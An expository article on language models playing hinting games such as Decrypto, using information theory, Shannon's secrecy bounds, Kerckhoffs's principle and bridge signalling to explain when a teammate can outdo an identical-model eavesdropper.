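# Where the informational advantage comes from when teammate and eavesdropper are the same language model

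## Hinting games with a teammate and an eavesdropper

In a hinting game, a speaker gives a public hint about a message that only the speaker knows. The speaker wants a teammate to decode the message from the hint, and an eavesdropper who hears the same hint to fail. Several popular board games work this way. Researchers now have large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive) play them too, partly because these models increasingly act among other agents, some of which are not friendly.

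The teammate and the eavesdropper receive the same hint, so the speaker needs one that is easier for the teammate to decode than for the eavesdropper. Making the hint harder or easier for both doesn't solve the problem, because both would then miss it or both would decode it. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026), a study of how well language models communicate by implication, defines success precisely. Let A be the intended audience, which contains at least one listener but not all of them, and let S be the set of listeners who decode the hint. The speaker scores if and only if S = A.

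### Decrypto, turn by turn

Decrypto is the board game that fits the three roles most closely. In Scorpion Masqué's *Decrypto Rules* (2019), two teams of two to four players send coded messages and try to read each other's. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, reduce the game to three players for language models. They use the names from cryptographers' examples: Alice for the speaker, Bob for the teammate and Eve for the eavesdropper.

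Before the game starts, the speaker and the teammate receive four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same throughout. The eavesdropper never receives them. The keywords come from a pool of 680 words, enough for more than 8.8 billion combinations, so a model is unlikely to have memorised a particular game.

Each turn, the speaker draws a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4. There are 24 such codes, and none comes up twice in a game. The speaker then gives three public hints, one for each digit in order, each pointing to the keyword with that number. The teammate and the eavesdropper independently guess the whole code. Everyone then learns the code and both guesses, and the hints go into a public record that lists every hint so far by digit.

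A turn counts as a miscommunication if the teammate guesses wrong and as an intercept if the eavesdropper guesses right. A single turn can be both. The speaker and teammate lose after two miscommunications or two intercepts, and they win if they get through eight turns without reaching either limit.

Hints must be real words (proper names count) and must refer to the keyword's meaning, never its spelling or sound. They must also rely on publicly available information. Scorpion Masqué allows a reference to an obscure seventeenth-century Croatian poet but forbids one to what the speaker had for breakfast or to a married couple's pet names. This rules out most of the private knowledge that old friends could exploit and leaves the four keywords as the main thing that the teammate has and the eavesdropper lacks.

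(Readers who own the game will notice some changes. The publisher's own three-player version lasts five rounds, rules out interception in the first, and hands the eavesdropper an interception token whenever the other two fail to communicate.)

Suppose the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, in that order, and the code on the first turn is 2-3-4. The speaker offers "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The teammate knows that the bass is a jazz instrument, Zeus throws thunderbolts and planes take off, so they match the clues to the keywords and get 2-3-4. The eavesdropper knows just as much about Zeus but doesn't know which number he belongs to. All 24 codes look equally likely, so a guess succeeds about 4% of the time.

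After the reveal, the eavesdropper knows that "bass" was a hint for 2, "Zeus" for 3 and "takeoff" for 4, and still has no hint for 1. If a later code contains a 3 and the speaker says "lightning", the eavesdropper can match it to "Zeus" without knowing that the keyword is "thunder". So the eavesdropper can intercept an obvious hint on the first turn only by luck, but the hint stays in the record, and no later hint for the same digit should resemble it.

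Lupu and colleagues set a second turn with the same keywords as a puzzle for their readers. The hints are "two", "clone" and "AC/DC", and the code is 4-1-3. "Two" stands for two dimensions, hence a plane. Programmers can "clone" and "star" projects on GitHub, and anyone who misses that connection may still think of the clone troopers in *Star Wars*. AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". An eavesdropper with only the first turn's record would find nothing resembling "two" under 4, and might well put a rock band next to "bass", under 2. That helps the speaker, but a careless teammate might also put a rock band under "jazz".

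Two more examples from the benchmark use the same keywords (condition, task, issue, device) and the same second-turn code (3-4-1), so they show how much the choice of hints matters. In a sample prompt, the hints are "conflict", "tool" and "state", while the record already has "problem" under 3, "machine" under 4 and "status" under 1. These are easy to match without knowing the keywords. In a screenshot of the interface for human players, the record has "problem", "iphone" and "pristine" under those numbers, and the new hints are "github", "xbox" and "shampoo". (Programmers report faults on GitHub as "issues", and shampoo presumably leads to "condition" through conditioner.) The teammate there got the code right, while the eavesdropper answered 2-4-1, getting only the first digit wrong.

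The dilemma also has a formula. For a set of hints *h* and an intended code *m*, Lupu and colleagues give the speaker the utility

$$U(h, m) = \beta \log P_{\text{lit}}(m \mid h) + \varepsilon \log\big(1 - P_{\text{Eve}}(m \mid h)\big)$$

Here P_lit is the probability that a literal-minded listener who holds the keywords decodes the hints correctly, and P_Eve is the probability that the eavesdropper does. The weights β and ε, each between 0 and 1, measure how much a miscommunication and an intercept, respectively, would hurt on this turn. For example, ε is 0 on the eighth turn if there have been no intercepts, because the team can no longer lose the game from a single one.

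Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Set both weights to 1 and use natural logarithms:

| Hints | Listener with keywords decodes | Eavesdropper decodes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95% | 80% | −1.66 |
| Obscure | 10% | 5% | −2.35 |
| Well aimed | 80% | 20% | −0.45 |
| Middling for both | 50% | 50% | −1.39 |

The well-aimed hints win easily because the teammate's chance of guessing correctly is much higher than the eavesdropper's. The last row shows that moderate difficulty doesn't explain their success.

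### Related games

In The Chameleon, the eavesdropper is hidden among the teammates. Everyone sees a list of possible words, and everyone except one player (the chameleon) knows which is the secret word. Each player in turn says a single related word, and then the players vote on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is voted out can still win by naming the secret word. Big Potato's *How to Play The Chameleon* warns that an overly obvious word gives the secret away, while an overly cryptic one makes its speaker look like the chameleon. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, run the game with language models, normally with four players and sixteen possible words, and skip the discussion before the vote.

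In Dixit, a game played with picture cards, a storyteller privately picks a card from a hand of six and gives a hint for it. The other players each add a card of their own that suits the hint, and everyone but the storyteller votes on which card was the storyteller's (Asmodee, *Dixit Rulebook*, 2022). The storyteller scores three points if some but not all of the voters find the card, and nothing otherwise. The score doesn't depend on which voters find it, and no voter starts with a secret that the others lack. Ahuja and colleagues follow these rules in a game called Visual Allusions, but in some runs they give two of the four players the same ten short stories, so that one can allude to something that only the other has read.

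The second game, Attuned, is based on Wavelength, in which two teams compete to guess a point on a scale. The speaker sees a scale between two opposites, such as ephemeral and permanent, and a secret target from 0 to 100. The teammate and the two opponents see only the scale and the speaker's hint. The speaker wants the teammate's guess to be closer to the target than the opponents' guess. Each team of two has its own ten stories, with no overlap between the two sets.

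### One model in several seats

When people play, the teammate and the eavesdropper are different minds. But the same language model can play both roles, so the two players need not differ in the way two people do.

A language model's weights are a large collection of numbers that stay fixed after training. When the model receives a text (the prompt), it uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An instance is one running copy of a model, with a particular prompt and particular random draws. Two instances of the same model share the same weights, so they can differ only in their prompts and random draws.

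A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's output. Lupu and colleagues have their models play Decrypto at a temperature of 0.6, and Ahuja and colleagues use 1.0, which makes the output more random. At 0, the program always picks the most likely continuation, though the output of some commercial models still varies a little.

What one instance works out reaches another only as text in a prompt. Karabag and colleagues open a new conversation for each player in each game, and Ahuja and colleagues make every call to a model independent, with no memory of earlier rounds unless they add it. Shared weights also don't guarantee that two instances will make the same association. In one Decrypto game where Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, played all three roles, the speaker gave "biology" as a hint for "cell" and the teammate took it to mean "mother".

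In the Decrypto benchmark, the teammate and eavesdropper differ only in the text they receive as input. Both prompts open with the same rules and contain the same record of past turns and the same three new hints, but the teammate's prompt also lists the four keywords. A smaller difference is that each role gets its own instructions with a short worked example. Each player's earlier answers also stay in its own context, so the two texts diverge further as the game goes on.

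In same-model play, instances of one model fill all the roles in a game, while in cross-play different models, or people and models, fill them. Lupu and colleagues sometimes use one model as both speaker and teammate and another as eavesdropper, and sometimes hold the eavesdropper fixed and pair a speaker with an unfamiliar teammate, who may be human. Karabag and colleagues match a group of identical non-chameleons with a chameleon that is either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5. In Attuned, the two members of a team are always copies of one model and the opposing team is a different model, so it counts as cross-play even though speaker and teammate match.

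In cross-play, where the listeners are different models, one may have an advantage because it reasons better or knows more. Lupu and colleagues suggest that a newer model could hint at "plane" by naming a politician who was recently in the news over one. An older opponent whose training data end before the story broke could not follow the hint. Same-model play removes these advantages. Karabag and colleagues point out that instances of one model have the same knowledge and reasoning, which they compare to a strategy that the players share in advance. The comparison is fair for the non-chameleons, but a chameleon that is the same model has that knowledge and reasoning too.

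The last term, listener modelling, means choosing a hint by working out what each listener knows and would infer from it. It is part of what psychologists call theory of mind. The "two, clone, AC/DC" turn is a clear example, since its authors chose "two" because they expected many of their readers to know some mathematics, and "clone" because they expected them to know GitHub. A speaker can also simply give the first word that comes to mind for each keyword, without considering the listeners. Either method can lead the teammate to guess right and the eavesdropper to guess wrong, so the result of a turn does not show which one the speaker used.

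In The Aesopian Author, a further game from Ahuja and colleagues, a model writes stories about a topic that a fictional state has banned. A critic should recognise the topic, and an inquisitor should mistake the story for harmless praise of something the state approves of. Both readers are always Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, so that neither is more capable and the author has to rely on the different information they have. The critic has all the author's earlier stories, while the inquisitor has a profile of the author and a file of its own past verdicts. Decrypto has the same structure when the same model plays both listeners, with four keywords in place of the stories and the file.

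## Why identical listeners with identical inputs have no advantage

If the program running Decrypto left the four keywords out of the teammate's prompt and gave both listeners the same instructions, the teammate and the eavesdropper would be two instances of one model reading the same text. No hint could then favour one of them on average. Real experiments often break one of the premises of this argument.

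### Equal inputs give equal odds

As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a study of how consistently small models answer repeated questions, explains, a function called the softmax supplies the probabilities for each random draw. It computes them from scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is τ, its probability is

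$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The model reaches an answer such as "2-3-4" by drawing many tokens in sequence, usually including some written reasoning first. Each token's score depends only on the weights and the text so far. The weights, the prompt and the sampling settings therefore fix the probability of every possible answer, but not which answer a given run produces.

If two listeners have the same weights, prompt and settings, then for any hint *h* both have the same probability *p(h)* of decoding it. The expected decoding gap, the teammate's success rate minus the eavesdropper's, is therefore *p(h)* − *p(h)* = 0. Since this holds for every hint, it also holds for any mixture of hints and any method of choosing them. The speaker can make a hint easier or harder, but this changes both listeners' chances by the same amount.

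Identical listeners with identical inputs do equally well on average, but short experiments will show gaps by chance. If each listener decodes half the hints, the gap between their measured success rates over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a gap of that size in either direction would not be unusual.

The argument also assumes that the speaker chooses the hint without knowing how the listeners' random draws will fall. Computers generate these draws from a starting number called a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users set a seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable even above temperature zero. A speaker who knew the teammate's seed and could run a copy of the teammate might test hints on the copy until one worked. If every hint had a 50% chance of working,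 this teammate would always succeed, while an eavesdropper with an unknown seed would succeed half the time. The seed would then work as a key, even though both listeners had the same prompt. The speakers in Decrypto and the related games don't get the teammate's seed.

### The chance floor

Listeners with equal odds can still give different answers. If each one decodes a hint with probability *p*, independently of the other, the teammate is right and the eavesdropper wrong with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This rate is the chance floor, and it is highest when *p* is one half, at 25%. A speaker that cannot favour the teammate can therefore appear to do so in up to a quarter of rounds.

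The opposite result, with the eavesdropper right and the teammate wrong, is equally likely. Subtracting its rate from the rate of apparent success gives exactly the decoding gap, because the rounds in which both listeners are right cancel out. Ahuja and colleagues use such a measure, the spark coefficient, for their Dixit-like game. They take the rate at which a player's partner decodes that player's clues, subtract the other listeners' average rate, and average the result over both partners' turns as storyteller. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Its expected value for identical listeners is zero however hard the clues are, so the chance floor doesn't inflate it.

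The floor also limits the utility a speaker can achieve under the formula from Lupu and colleagues. With both weights set to 1 and both listeners decoding with probability *p*, the utility is log *p* + log(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of −1.39 at *p* = ½. In the earlier table of invented hints, the hints that were middling for both listeners had this score, well below the −0.45 of the well-aimed ones. When the listeners are identical, no hint can be well-aimed, so middling hints are the best available.

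Dixit has a higher floor, because the storyteller doesn't need any particular listener to succeed. With three listeners, the probability that some but not all of them find the card is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

which reaches 75%. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, compare clues from people and from models in five-player Dixit, where there are four guessers and the maximum is 87.5%.

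| Each listener's chance of decoding | Teammate right, eavesdropper wrong | Some but not all of three | Some but not all of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 9% | 27% | 34% |
| 30% or 70% | 21% | 63% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 87.5% |

To reach the bottom row, the speaker has to judge how hard a clue is, but doesn't need to know how one listener differs from another. In one of their prompts, Kommers and colleagues ask the storyteller for a clue that exactly two of the four guessers would solve. Identical guessers would meet even this narrower target up to 37.5% of the time.

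The *p* in these formulas is for a single hint, and using an average over many hints makes the floor too high. Suppose that half of a speaker's hints are obvious (each listener decodes 90% of them) and half are obscure (each decodes 10%). Using the average of 50% gives a floor of 25%, but the true floor is 9% for both kinds of hint, and therefore 9% overall. In general, the floor is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) minus the variance of *p* across hints, where *p̄* is the average. The same hints are easy or hard for every copy of a model, so this correction can be large.

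A control condition in The Aesopian Author shows how selective success can arise without anyone trying for it. Ahuja and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write up to ten stories per game solely about the topic that the fictional state approves of. An average of 0.40 stories per game still counted as successes, because the critic saw the banned topic in them and the inquisitor did not. The two readers agreed on about 8.65 stories, which leaves roughly 0.95 in which only the inquisitor saw the banned topic. The disagreements thus ran slightly against the author. (The readers had different background material, so 0.40 isn't a pure measure of the chance floor.)

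### When the output is not random

Temperature zero removes the random draws, so each hint's *p* is either 0 or 1, and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0. Identical listeners are then either both right or both wrong, so the chance floor disappears. The same happens above temperature zero if both listeners have the same seed and the software is fully repeatable.

Few commercial services give exactly repeatable results. A server usually handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round the results of their additions, a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch but still give the same prompt different scores in different batches. According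 to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. One changed word early in a listener's reasoning may then lead to a different code.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation across several kinds of processor and batch size. It was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at temperature zero, some randomness may therefore remain in how a listener interprets ambiguous hints. This gives the teammate no expected advantage if both listeners' requests go through the same mix of batches. Running all the teammates in large batches and all the eavesdroppers one at a time would introduce a real difference between them, but rounding errors are unrelated to the code and should help about as often as they hurt.

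### What a private input must supply

To get beyond the floor, the teammate needs something that the eavesdropper lacks. Information theory gives an exact condition for when this can help. Let *C* be the secret code, *U* the hint, *K* the teammate's private input and *Z* everything else that the eavesdropper has, including the rules and the public record. Assume that the teammate has *Z* as well. An ideal teammate, one who draws every valid conclusion from the available evidence, can beat an equally ideal eavesdropper only if

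$$I(C;K \mid U,Z) = H(C \mid U,Z) - H(C \mid U,Z,K) > 0$$

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The quantity on the left, the conditional mutual information, is how much *K* would reduce uncertainty about the code, on average, for someone who already had the hint and everything else the eavesdropper has. If this quantity is zero, *K* leaves the probability of every code unchanged, and the two ideal listeners do equally well.

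The smallest useful example uses one bit each for the message, key and hint. The speaker tosses a fair coin to get the message *C*, either 0 or 1. An earlier fair toss gave the key *K*, which the speaker and teammate both have. The hint is *U* = *C* XOR *K*, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ.

| Message *C* | Key *K* | Hint *U* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
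| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. The key alone doesn't help in guessing the message, because the two came from separate tosses. The hint alone doesn't help either, since a hint of 1 could mean a message of 0 with a key of 1, or a message of 1 with a key of 0. But a teammate with both the hint and the key knows the message. So *I*(*C*;*K*) is 0 bits and *I*(*C*;*K* | *U*) is 1 bit. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes how two independent variables can become correlated in the presence of a third. The teammate here decodes every message and the eavesdropper half of them, so the gap is 50 percentage points. In half of all rounds, the teammate is right and the eavesdropper is wrong, which is twice the highest possible chance floor for two listeners.

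The example works only because the speaker used the key. If the hint had been *C* itself, both listeners would have known the message, and if it had been a fresh coin toss, neither would have, with or without the key. The same holds in any game that draws its codes at random and independently of *K*. Unless *K* influences the choice of hint, the hint can't connect *K* to the code, so it doesn't help to give the teammate a secret that the speaker doesn't know or doesn't use.

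Decrypto's keywords work much like the key in this example. They don't help in guessing the code before the first hints arrive. After that, the teammate can use them to identify the code, while the eavesdropper still has about 4.6 bits of uncertainty (24 equally likely codes). Later the public record becomes part of *Z*. When new hints closely resemble old ones, as "conflict", "tool" and "state" did, the keywords are still secret but give the teammate little information that the eavesdropper lacks.

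Even a positive value doesn't guarantee a decoding gap. Suppose the hint leaves two possible codes, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the private input raises the probability of the more likely code to 65% half the time and lowers it to 55% the other half. The teammate has learned something, but its best guess is the same code as before and is still right 60% of the time.

Cryptographers have long studied the same arrangement. As Maurer and Wolf (1997), in *Unconditionally Secure Secret-Key Agreement and the Intrinsic Conditional Mutual Information*, explain, Claude Shannon's classic model of a cipher gives the eavesdropper an identical copy of the coded message, and the only difference between the listeners is the key. (Shannon also worked out how long a key must be for perfect secrecy.)

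Gisin and Wolf, in *Linking Classical and Quantum Key Agreement*, give a limit on the rate at which two players who start without a key can create a secret one by talking in public. If *X* and *Y* are the data that the two players start with, and *Z* is the eavesdropper's, the rate can't exceed *I*(*X*;*Y* | *Z*). If all the messages go one way, as hints do, one player must also start with more information about the other's data than the eavesdropper has. These limits apply to eavesdroppers with unlimited computing power.

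The teammate can sometimes gain an advantage over the eavesdropper without starting ahead. Maurer and Wolf consider a satellite that broadcasts random bits to all three players, whose receivers make independent errors. The speaker and teammate can produce a secret key even if the eavesdropper has the best receiver. The speaker combines one new bit with a block of received bits and announces the result, and the teammate publicly accepts only the blocks that decode without any disagreement. Keeping only these blocks leaves the two players with fewer errors than the eavesdropper.

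Random sampling in language models can't play the part of the receivers' errors in the satellite method. That method relies on a common signal that the eavesdropper receives imperfectly, so the other two players' readings are related in a way that the eavesdropper can't fully account for. Instances of one model share only the weights and the prompt, and in this case the eavesdropper has both. Their separate random draws are unrelated, so the two players can't use them to build a key.

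### Gaps that do not come from information

Two listeners can also differ in ways that affect how well they decode without telling either of them anything about the code. The published Decrypto prompts contain an example. Each turn, Lupu and colleagues ask the teammate for "concise, step-by-step thinking" and tell it to double-check the order of its answer. They ask the eavesdropper for "very concise" thinking and don't repeat the instruction about checking. (Both roles get a general reminder about order at the start of the game.)

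In one game where Llama 3.1-8B played every role, the eavesdropper missed a win by giving the right digits in the wrong order. On the eighth and last turn, it correctly matched the hints "desk", "research" and "haunt" to 4, 2 and 1, but answered 1-2-4 instead of 4-2-1. The correct answer would have been its second intercept and won it the game. It seems to have made the same mistake on the turn before, when it answered 1-2-3 and the code was 3-2-1.

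One game can't show that the wording of the prompt was to blame. Lupu and colleagues also tried 625 combinations of prompts for the speaker and teammate, with two Llama models, and found that the average length of a game changed little. This is evidence against wording having a large effect in general. However, game length is a coarse measure, and the experiment didn't separately test the effect of the instruction to check the order.

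Such an effect isn't informational, whatever its size. An instruction that stays the same in every game can't reveal anything about a randomly drawn code, so its conditional mutual information with the code is zero. An ideal eavesdropper would check the order without a reminder. Swapping the two listeners' instructions would reverse any gap caused by the wording, but the listener with the keywords would keep any advantage that came from them.

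Differences in computing effort work the same way. A listener with a larger reasoning budget can consider more associations before answering, and one that samples several answers can choose the most common. If the message is a single bit and each sample is right 60% of the time, the majority of five samples is right 68% of the time, so a teammate with five samples has an 8-point advantage over an eavesdropper with one. A difference in temperature can have an even larger effect if the listeners answer without written reasoning. At temperature zero, the teammate would always give the likelier answer and be right every time, while an eavesdropper at temperature 1 would still be right 60% of the time. If the wrong answer were likelier, the teammate would always be wrong. The eavesdropper could remove any of these gaps by changing its settings, without learning anything new.

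Even the premise of equal weights needs checking. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists silent updates, in which a provider puts a new version behind an existing name, among the reasons a model's output can change. If an experimenter collects the teammate's answers one month and the eavesdropper's another, the two listeners may be different models.

### Why a teammate may fail to use its key

The condition on *K* describes an ideal listener, and real models fall short of that ideal. In the Decrypto game, the teammate took "biology" to mean "mother" even though the intended keyword, "cell", was in its prompt. Similarly, most people would find the XOR rule easy to apply to one bit but would be slow and make mistakes with a thousand, even though a thousand-bit key still determines the message completely.

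*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure of what a limited listener can gain from a variable. It replaces the ideal observer with a set *V* of prediction methods available to the listener. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the best method in *V* can achieve with the variable. If *V* contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the measure to listeners who already have other evidence. In a hinting game, the extended measure gives how much the key adds to the hint and the public record. If the listener's methods can't carry out the XOR, the key may add zero bits, even though an ideal listener would gain the whole message.

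Usable information is never negative, because its definition requires that the listener can always ignore the extra variable. A language model with fixed weights may be unable to do this. Anything added to its prompt can change its answer, including material it should ignore, so a private input can make a real teammate perform worse than an eavesdropper without it.

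## Shared secret keys

A key is a private input that the speaker and teammate share and that determines how hints map to meanings. In the XOR example, one secret bit gave the teammate an advantage of 50 percentage points. Long-established results in cryptography show how much a longer key can do, and they suit same-model play well because they assume an eavesdropper who knows everything except the key.

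### The eavesdropper knows the method

In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, defines it as the rule that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of key, and that everything else, including the algorithm, should count as public knowledge. Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Any secret can leak, so a system should depend on few of them, and they should be easy to replace. An army can change a key overnight, much faster than it can redesign its cipher machines.

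Assuming that the enemy knows the cipher is cautious with human opponents, who may or may not know it. The assumption is nearly true when the eavesdropper is an instance of the speaker's own model, because the speaker's way of turning a code into hints depends on its weights, and the eavesdropper has the same weights. If the speaker tends to hint at "thunder" with "Zeus", the eavesdropper would too in its place. An obscure association gives no protection by itself, because the eavesdropper has also learned it. The eavesdropper lacks only the speaker's private prompt and random draws, and the teammate doesn't have the draws either.

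Real eavesdroppers fall a little short of this limiting case. An eavesdropper's prompt may omit the fact that the speaker is the same model, and a model may be bad at predicting what it would write under a different prompt. Kerckhoffs would advise the speaker not to count on these obstacles and to rely only on the key.

### How long a key must be

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defines perfect secrecy: after intercepting the hint, the eavesdropper assigns every message the same probability as before. With *C* for the message, *U* for the hint and *K* for the key, this is possible only if

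$$H(K) \ge H(C)$$

For perfect secrecy, the key must have at least as much entropy as the message. To see why, suppose the eavesdropper hears a particular hint. Every message that was possible before must still be possible, so for each message there must be a key that turns it into this hint. Each message needs a different key, because otherwise the teammate, who has the hint and the key, couldn't tell which message the speaker meant. So there must be at least as many keys as messages.

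The general proof takes one line:

$$H(C) = H(C \mid U) \le H(C,K \mid U) = H(K \mid U) + H(C \mid U,K) = H(K \mid U) \le H(K)$$

The first equality is the condition for perfect secrecy. The term *H*(*C* | *U*,*K*) is zero because the teammate can always decode. The eavesdropper's uncertainty about the message therefore comes entirely from not knowing the key, so a small key can't completely hide a large message.

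A short key can still be useful in a hinting game, where it is enough for the eavesdropper to fail often. An eavesdropper who picks one of *n* equally likely keys at random will decode the hint at least 1/*n* of the time. A teammate who always decodes it can therefore have an advantage of at most 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50 percentage points for two keys, 75 for four and about 96 for 24.

Using a short key repeatedly is more dangerous, as Shannon showed with the Caesar cipher. This cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so it has 26 possible keys, or 4.7 bits. Shannon enciphered a passage that began inside the word "increases". An eavesdropper learns nothing new from the first enciphered letter. After three letters, four decipherments are still fairly probable. After four letters, two are, and after five, only the correct one remains.

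### Decrypto's first turn as a cipher

A Decrypto code is one of 24 equally likely possibilities, so it carries log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits. On the first turn, the team needs only the order of the keywords to be secret. The game deals the four keywords in random order, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so the order also carries 4.58 bits.

Take the hints "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff" again, and suppose the eavesdropper is brilliant. It works out that they point to jazz, thunder and plane, and even guesses that the fourth keyword is star. It still doesn't know which number belongs to which word, and each possible order gives a different code:

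| Keywords 1 to 4 | What "bass, Zeus, takeoff" means |
|---|---|
| star, jazz, thunder, plane | 2-3-4 |
| jazz, star, thunder, plane | 1-3-4 |
| plane, thunder, jazz, star | 3-2-1 |
| thunder, plane, star, jazz | 4-1-2 |
| (20 other orders) | (the 20 other codes) |

All 24 orders are equally likely, so even this eavesdropper can only guess. This is perfect secrecy with the shortest key that Shannon's bound allows. It requires only that the speaker choose hints for the words without regard to their numbers. A speaker who always gave vaguer hints for higher numbers would leak information about the code.

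The most obvious hint is the best one for the first turn alone, because even announcing the keywords themselves, if the rules allowed it, would be just as safe. In the earlier table of invented hints, the obvious ones scored −1.66 because the eavesdropper decoded 80% of them. On the first turn it decodes 4.2%, and the same hints score −0.09, better than anything in that table. A speaker can therefore reach a decoding gap of nearly 96 points without modeling either listener.

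### Enough key for a whole game

The full key is much larger than 4.58 bits because the keywords are secret too. Counting order, the 680-word pool that Lupu and colleagues use gives 680 × 679 × 678 × 677, or about 212 billion, possible keys. The eight codes of a full game can come in 24 × 23 × … × 17, or about 30 billion, sequences.

| | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One code | 24 | 4.58 |
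| Order of four keywords | 24 | 4.58 |
| Four ordered keywords from 680 | 212 billion | 37.6 |
| Eight codes without repeats | 30 billion | 34.8 |

The key is 2.8 bits longer than all the messages combined, so Shannon's bound doesn't rule out perfect secrecy for the whole game. If the rules didn't restrict hints, the speaker and teammate could nearly achieve this by agreeing on a cipher beforehand.

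For example, they could number all the possible keyword lists from 0 to about 212 billion and look up the number of their own list. They divide this number by 24 and keep the remainder as the shift for the first turn. Then they divide the quotient by 23 to get the second shift, divide again by 22, and so on down to 17. Each turn, the speaker starts at the true code in the list of unused codes, moves down by that turn's shift (returning to the top if necessary) and reads out the code there, such as "one, four, two". The teammate moves back up by the same amount. When the true code is revealed after the guesses, the eavesdropper learns that turn's shift but almost nothing about the next one.

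Against this cipher, the eavesdropper's chance of an intercept would rise only from 1 in 24 on the first turn to about 1 in 17 on the eighth. It would get two lucky intercepts in about 6% of games, and the team would win the rest. Real teams do much worse. Human pairs won four of the ten games that Lupu and colleagues recorded with Llama 3.1-70B, a larger model from Meta, as the eavesdropper.

Decrypto forbids this cipher because hints must refer to the meaning of the keywords, so "four" is not a valid hint for "thunder". The rule also blocks subtler versions. A speaker might hide a signal in the number of letters in a valid hint, but the hint would still have to point to its keyword, and an eavesdropper who knows the language can follow that link too.

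The rule keeps the speaker from using the key's 37.6 bits freely, because it effectively makes the players reuse parts of the key that a perfect cipher would use only once. In a full game of Decrypto, the speaker gives 24 hints for four keywords, an average of six each, and every hint for the second keyword has to point to jazz.

The rule also helps the teammate. Two instances of a model that start a game in separate conversations have had no chance to agree on a cipher, but because hints work through ordinary meaning, the teammate can decode them with only the keywords and knowledge of the language. Lupu and colleagues give their models the rule as an instruction in the prompt, so an experimenter who sees a surprisingly large gap should check that the hints follow it.

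### Encrypted signals in bridge

The rules of contract bridge impose something like Kerckhoffs's principle on human players. Four players, in two partnerships, are dealt 13 cards each and bid in an auction. One player, the declarer, then plays both their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up and is called the dummy. The two opponents, the defenders, can tell each other about their cards only by the cards they play, which the declarer also sees. Partners may agree on what a bid or a card means, but they may not keep the agreement private, so an ordinary signal is as informative to the declarer as to the other defender.

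The laws forbid private agreements, but the mathematician Peter Winkler found a way round this. As he explains in *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence*, nothing in the laws obliges players to reveal what they can deduce from their own cards. If two partners can each deduce a fact that the declarer can't, they can use it as a key.

Winkler's simplest example uses three cards, a king, a queen and a jack, dealt to a speaker, a teammate and an eavesdropper. Suppose the eavesdropper lets slip that they have the jack. The speaker can then announce, "The answer is yes if I hold the king and no if I hold the queen." The teammate has the other card and so knows which one the speaker holds, but the eavesdropper doesn't know. The speaker's card is therefore a one-bit key, just enough for a yes-or-no message.

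If the eavesdropper says nothing, the partners can still try to make a key. A speaker with the king says, "I hold either the king or the queen." If the teammate has the queen, they answer, "So do I", and the partners have their key. If the teammate has the jack, the attempt fails and the partners send no message. The partners can derive a key from the deal, without being given one, because each player's card gives information about the others' cards. In the notation of Gisin and Wolf's limit, *I*(*X*;*Y* | *Z*) is one bit here.

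Winkler uses a hand to show how the method works in real play. Defenders often begin with a card from their longest suit, and by agreement the card shows how many cards they have in that suit. Winkler has them choose between two such agreements, depending on whether the leading defender has an even or odd number of cards in another suit, the key suit. In this hand the key suit is hearts, because the declarer's bidding has already shown their number of hearts.

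The leader has three hearts, an odd number, so leads the fifth-highest diamond. The partner sees three hearts in their own hand and three in the dummy, and knows that the declarer has four. The leader must therefore have three, so the partner applies the odd agreement and reads the lead as coming from five diamonds. The declarer sees seven hearts and knows that the defenders have the other six, but not how they are divided. The declarer must therefore guess whether the defenders' diamonds are split four–four or five–three, and the right way to play the hand depends on the answer.

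The scheme can reveal more to the declarer than an unencrypted lead would. If the declarer can tell from the visible cards what the lead must mean, they can work backwards to learn whether the leader has an odd or even number of hearts. Winkler calls this "turning the key".

Fully disclosing such methods doesn't help the opponents. In Winkler's comic story *My Night at the Cryppie Club*, the narrator asks an opponent which suit the bidder was asking about. The opponent answers that it was diamonds if the bidder holds the ace of spades, hearts if it's the king, and clubs if it's the queen. The bidder's partner has promised two of these three cards and so knows who holds the third. The narrator now understands the method completely but still doesn't know which suit to lead.

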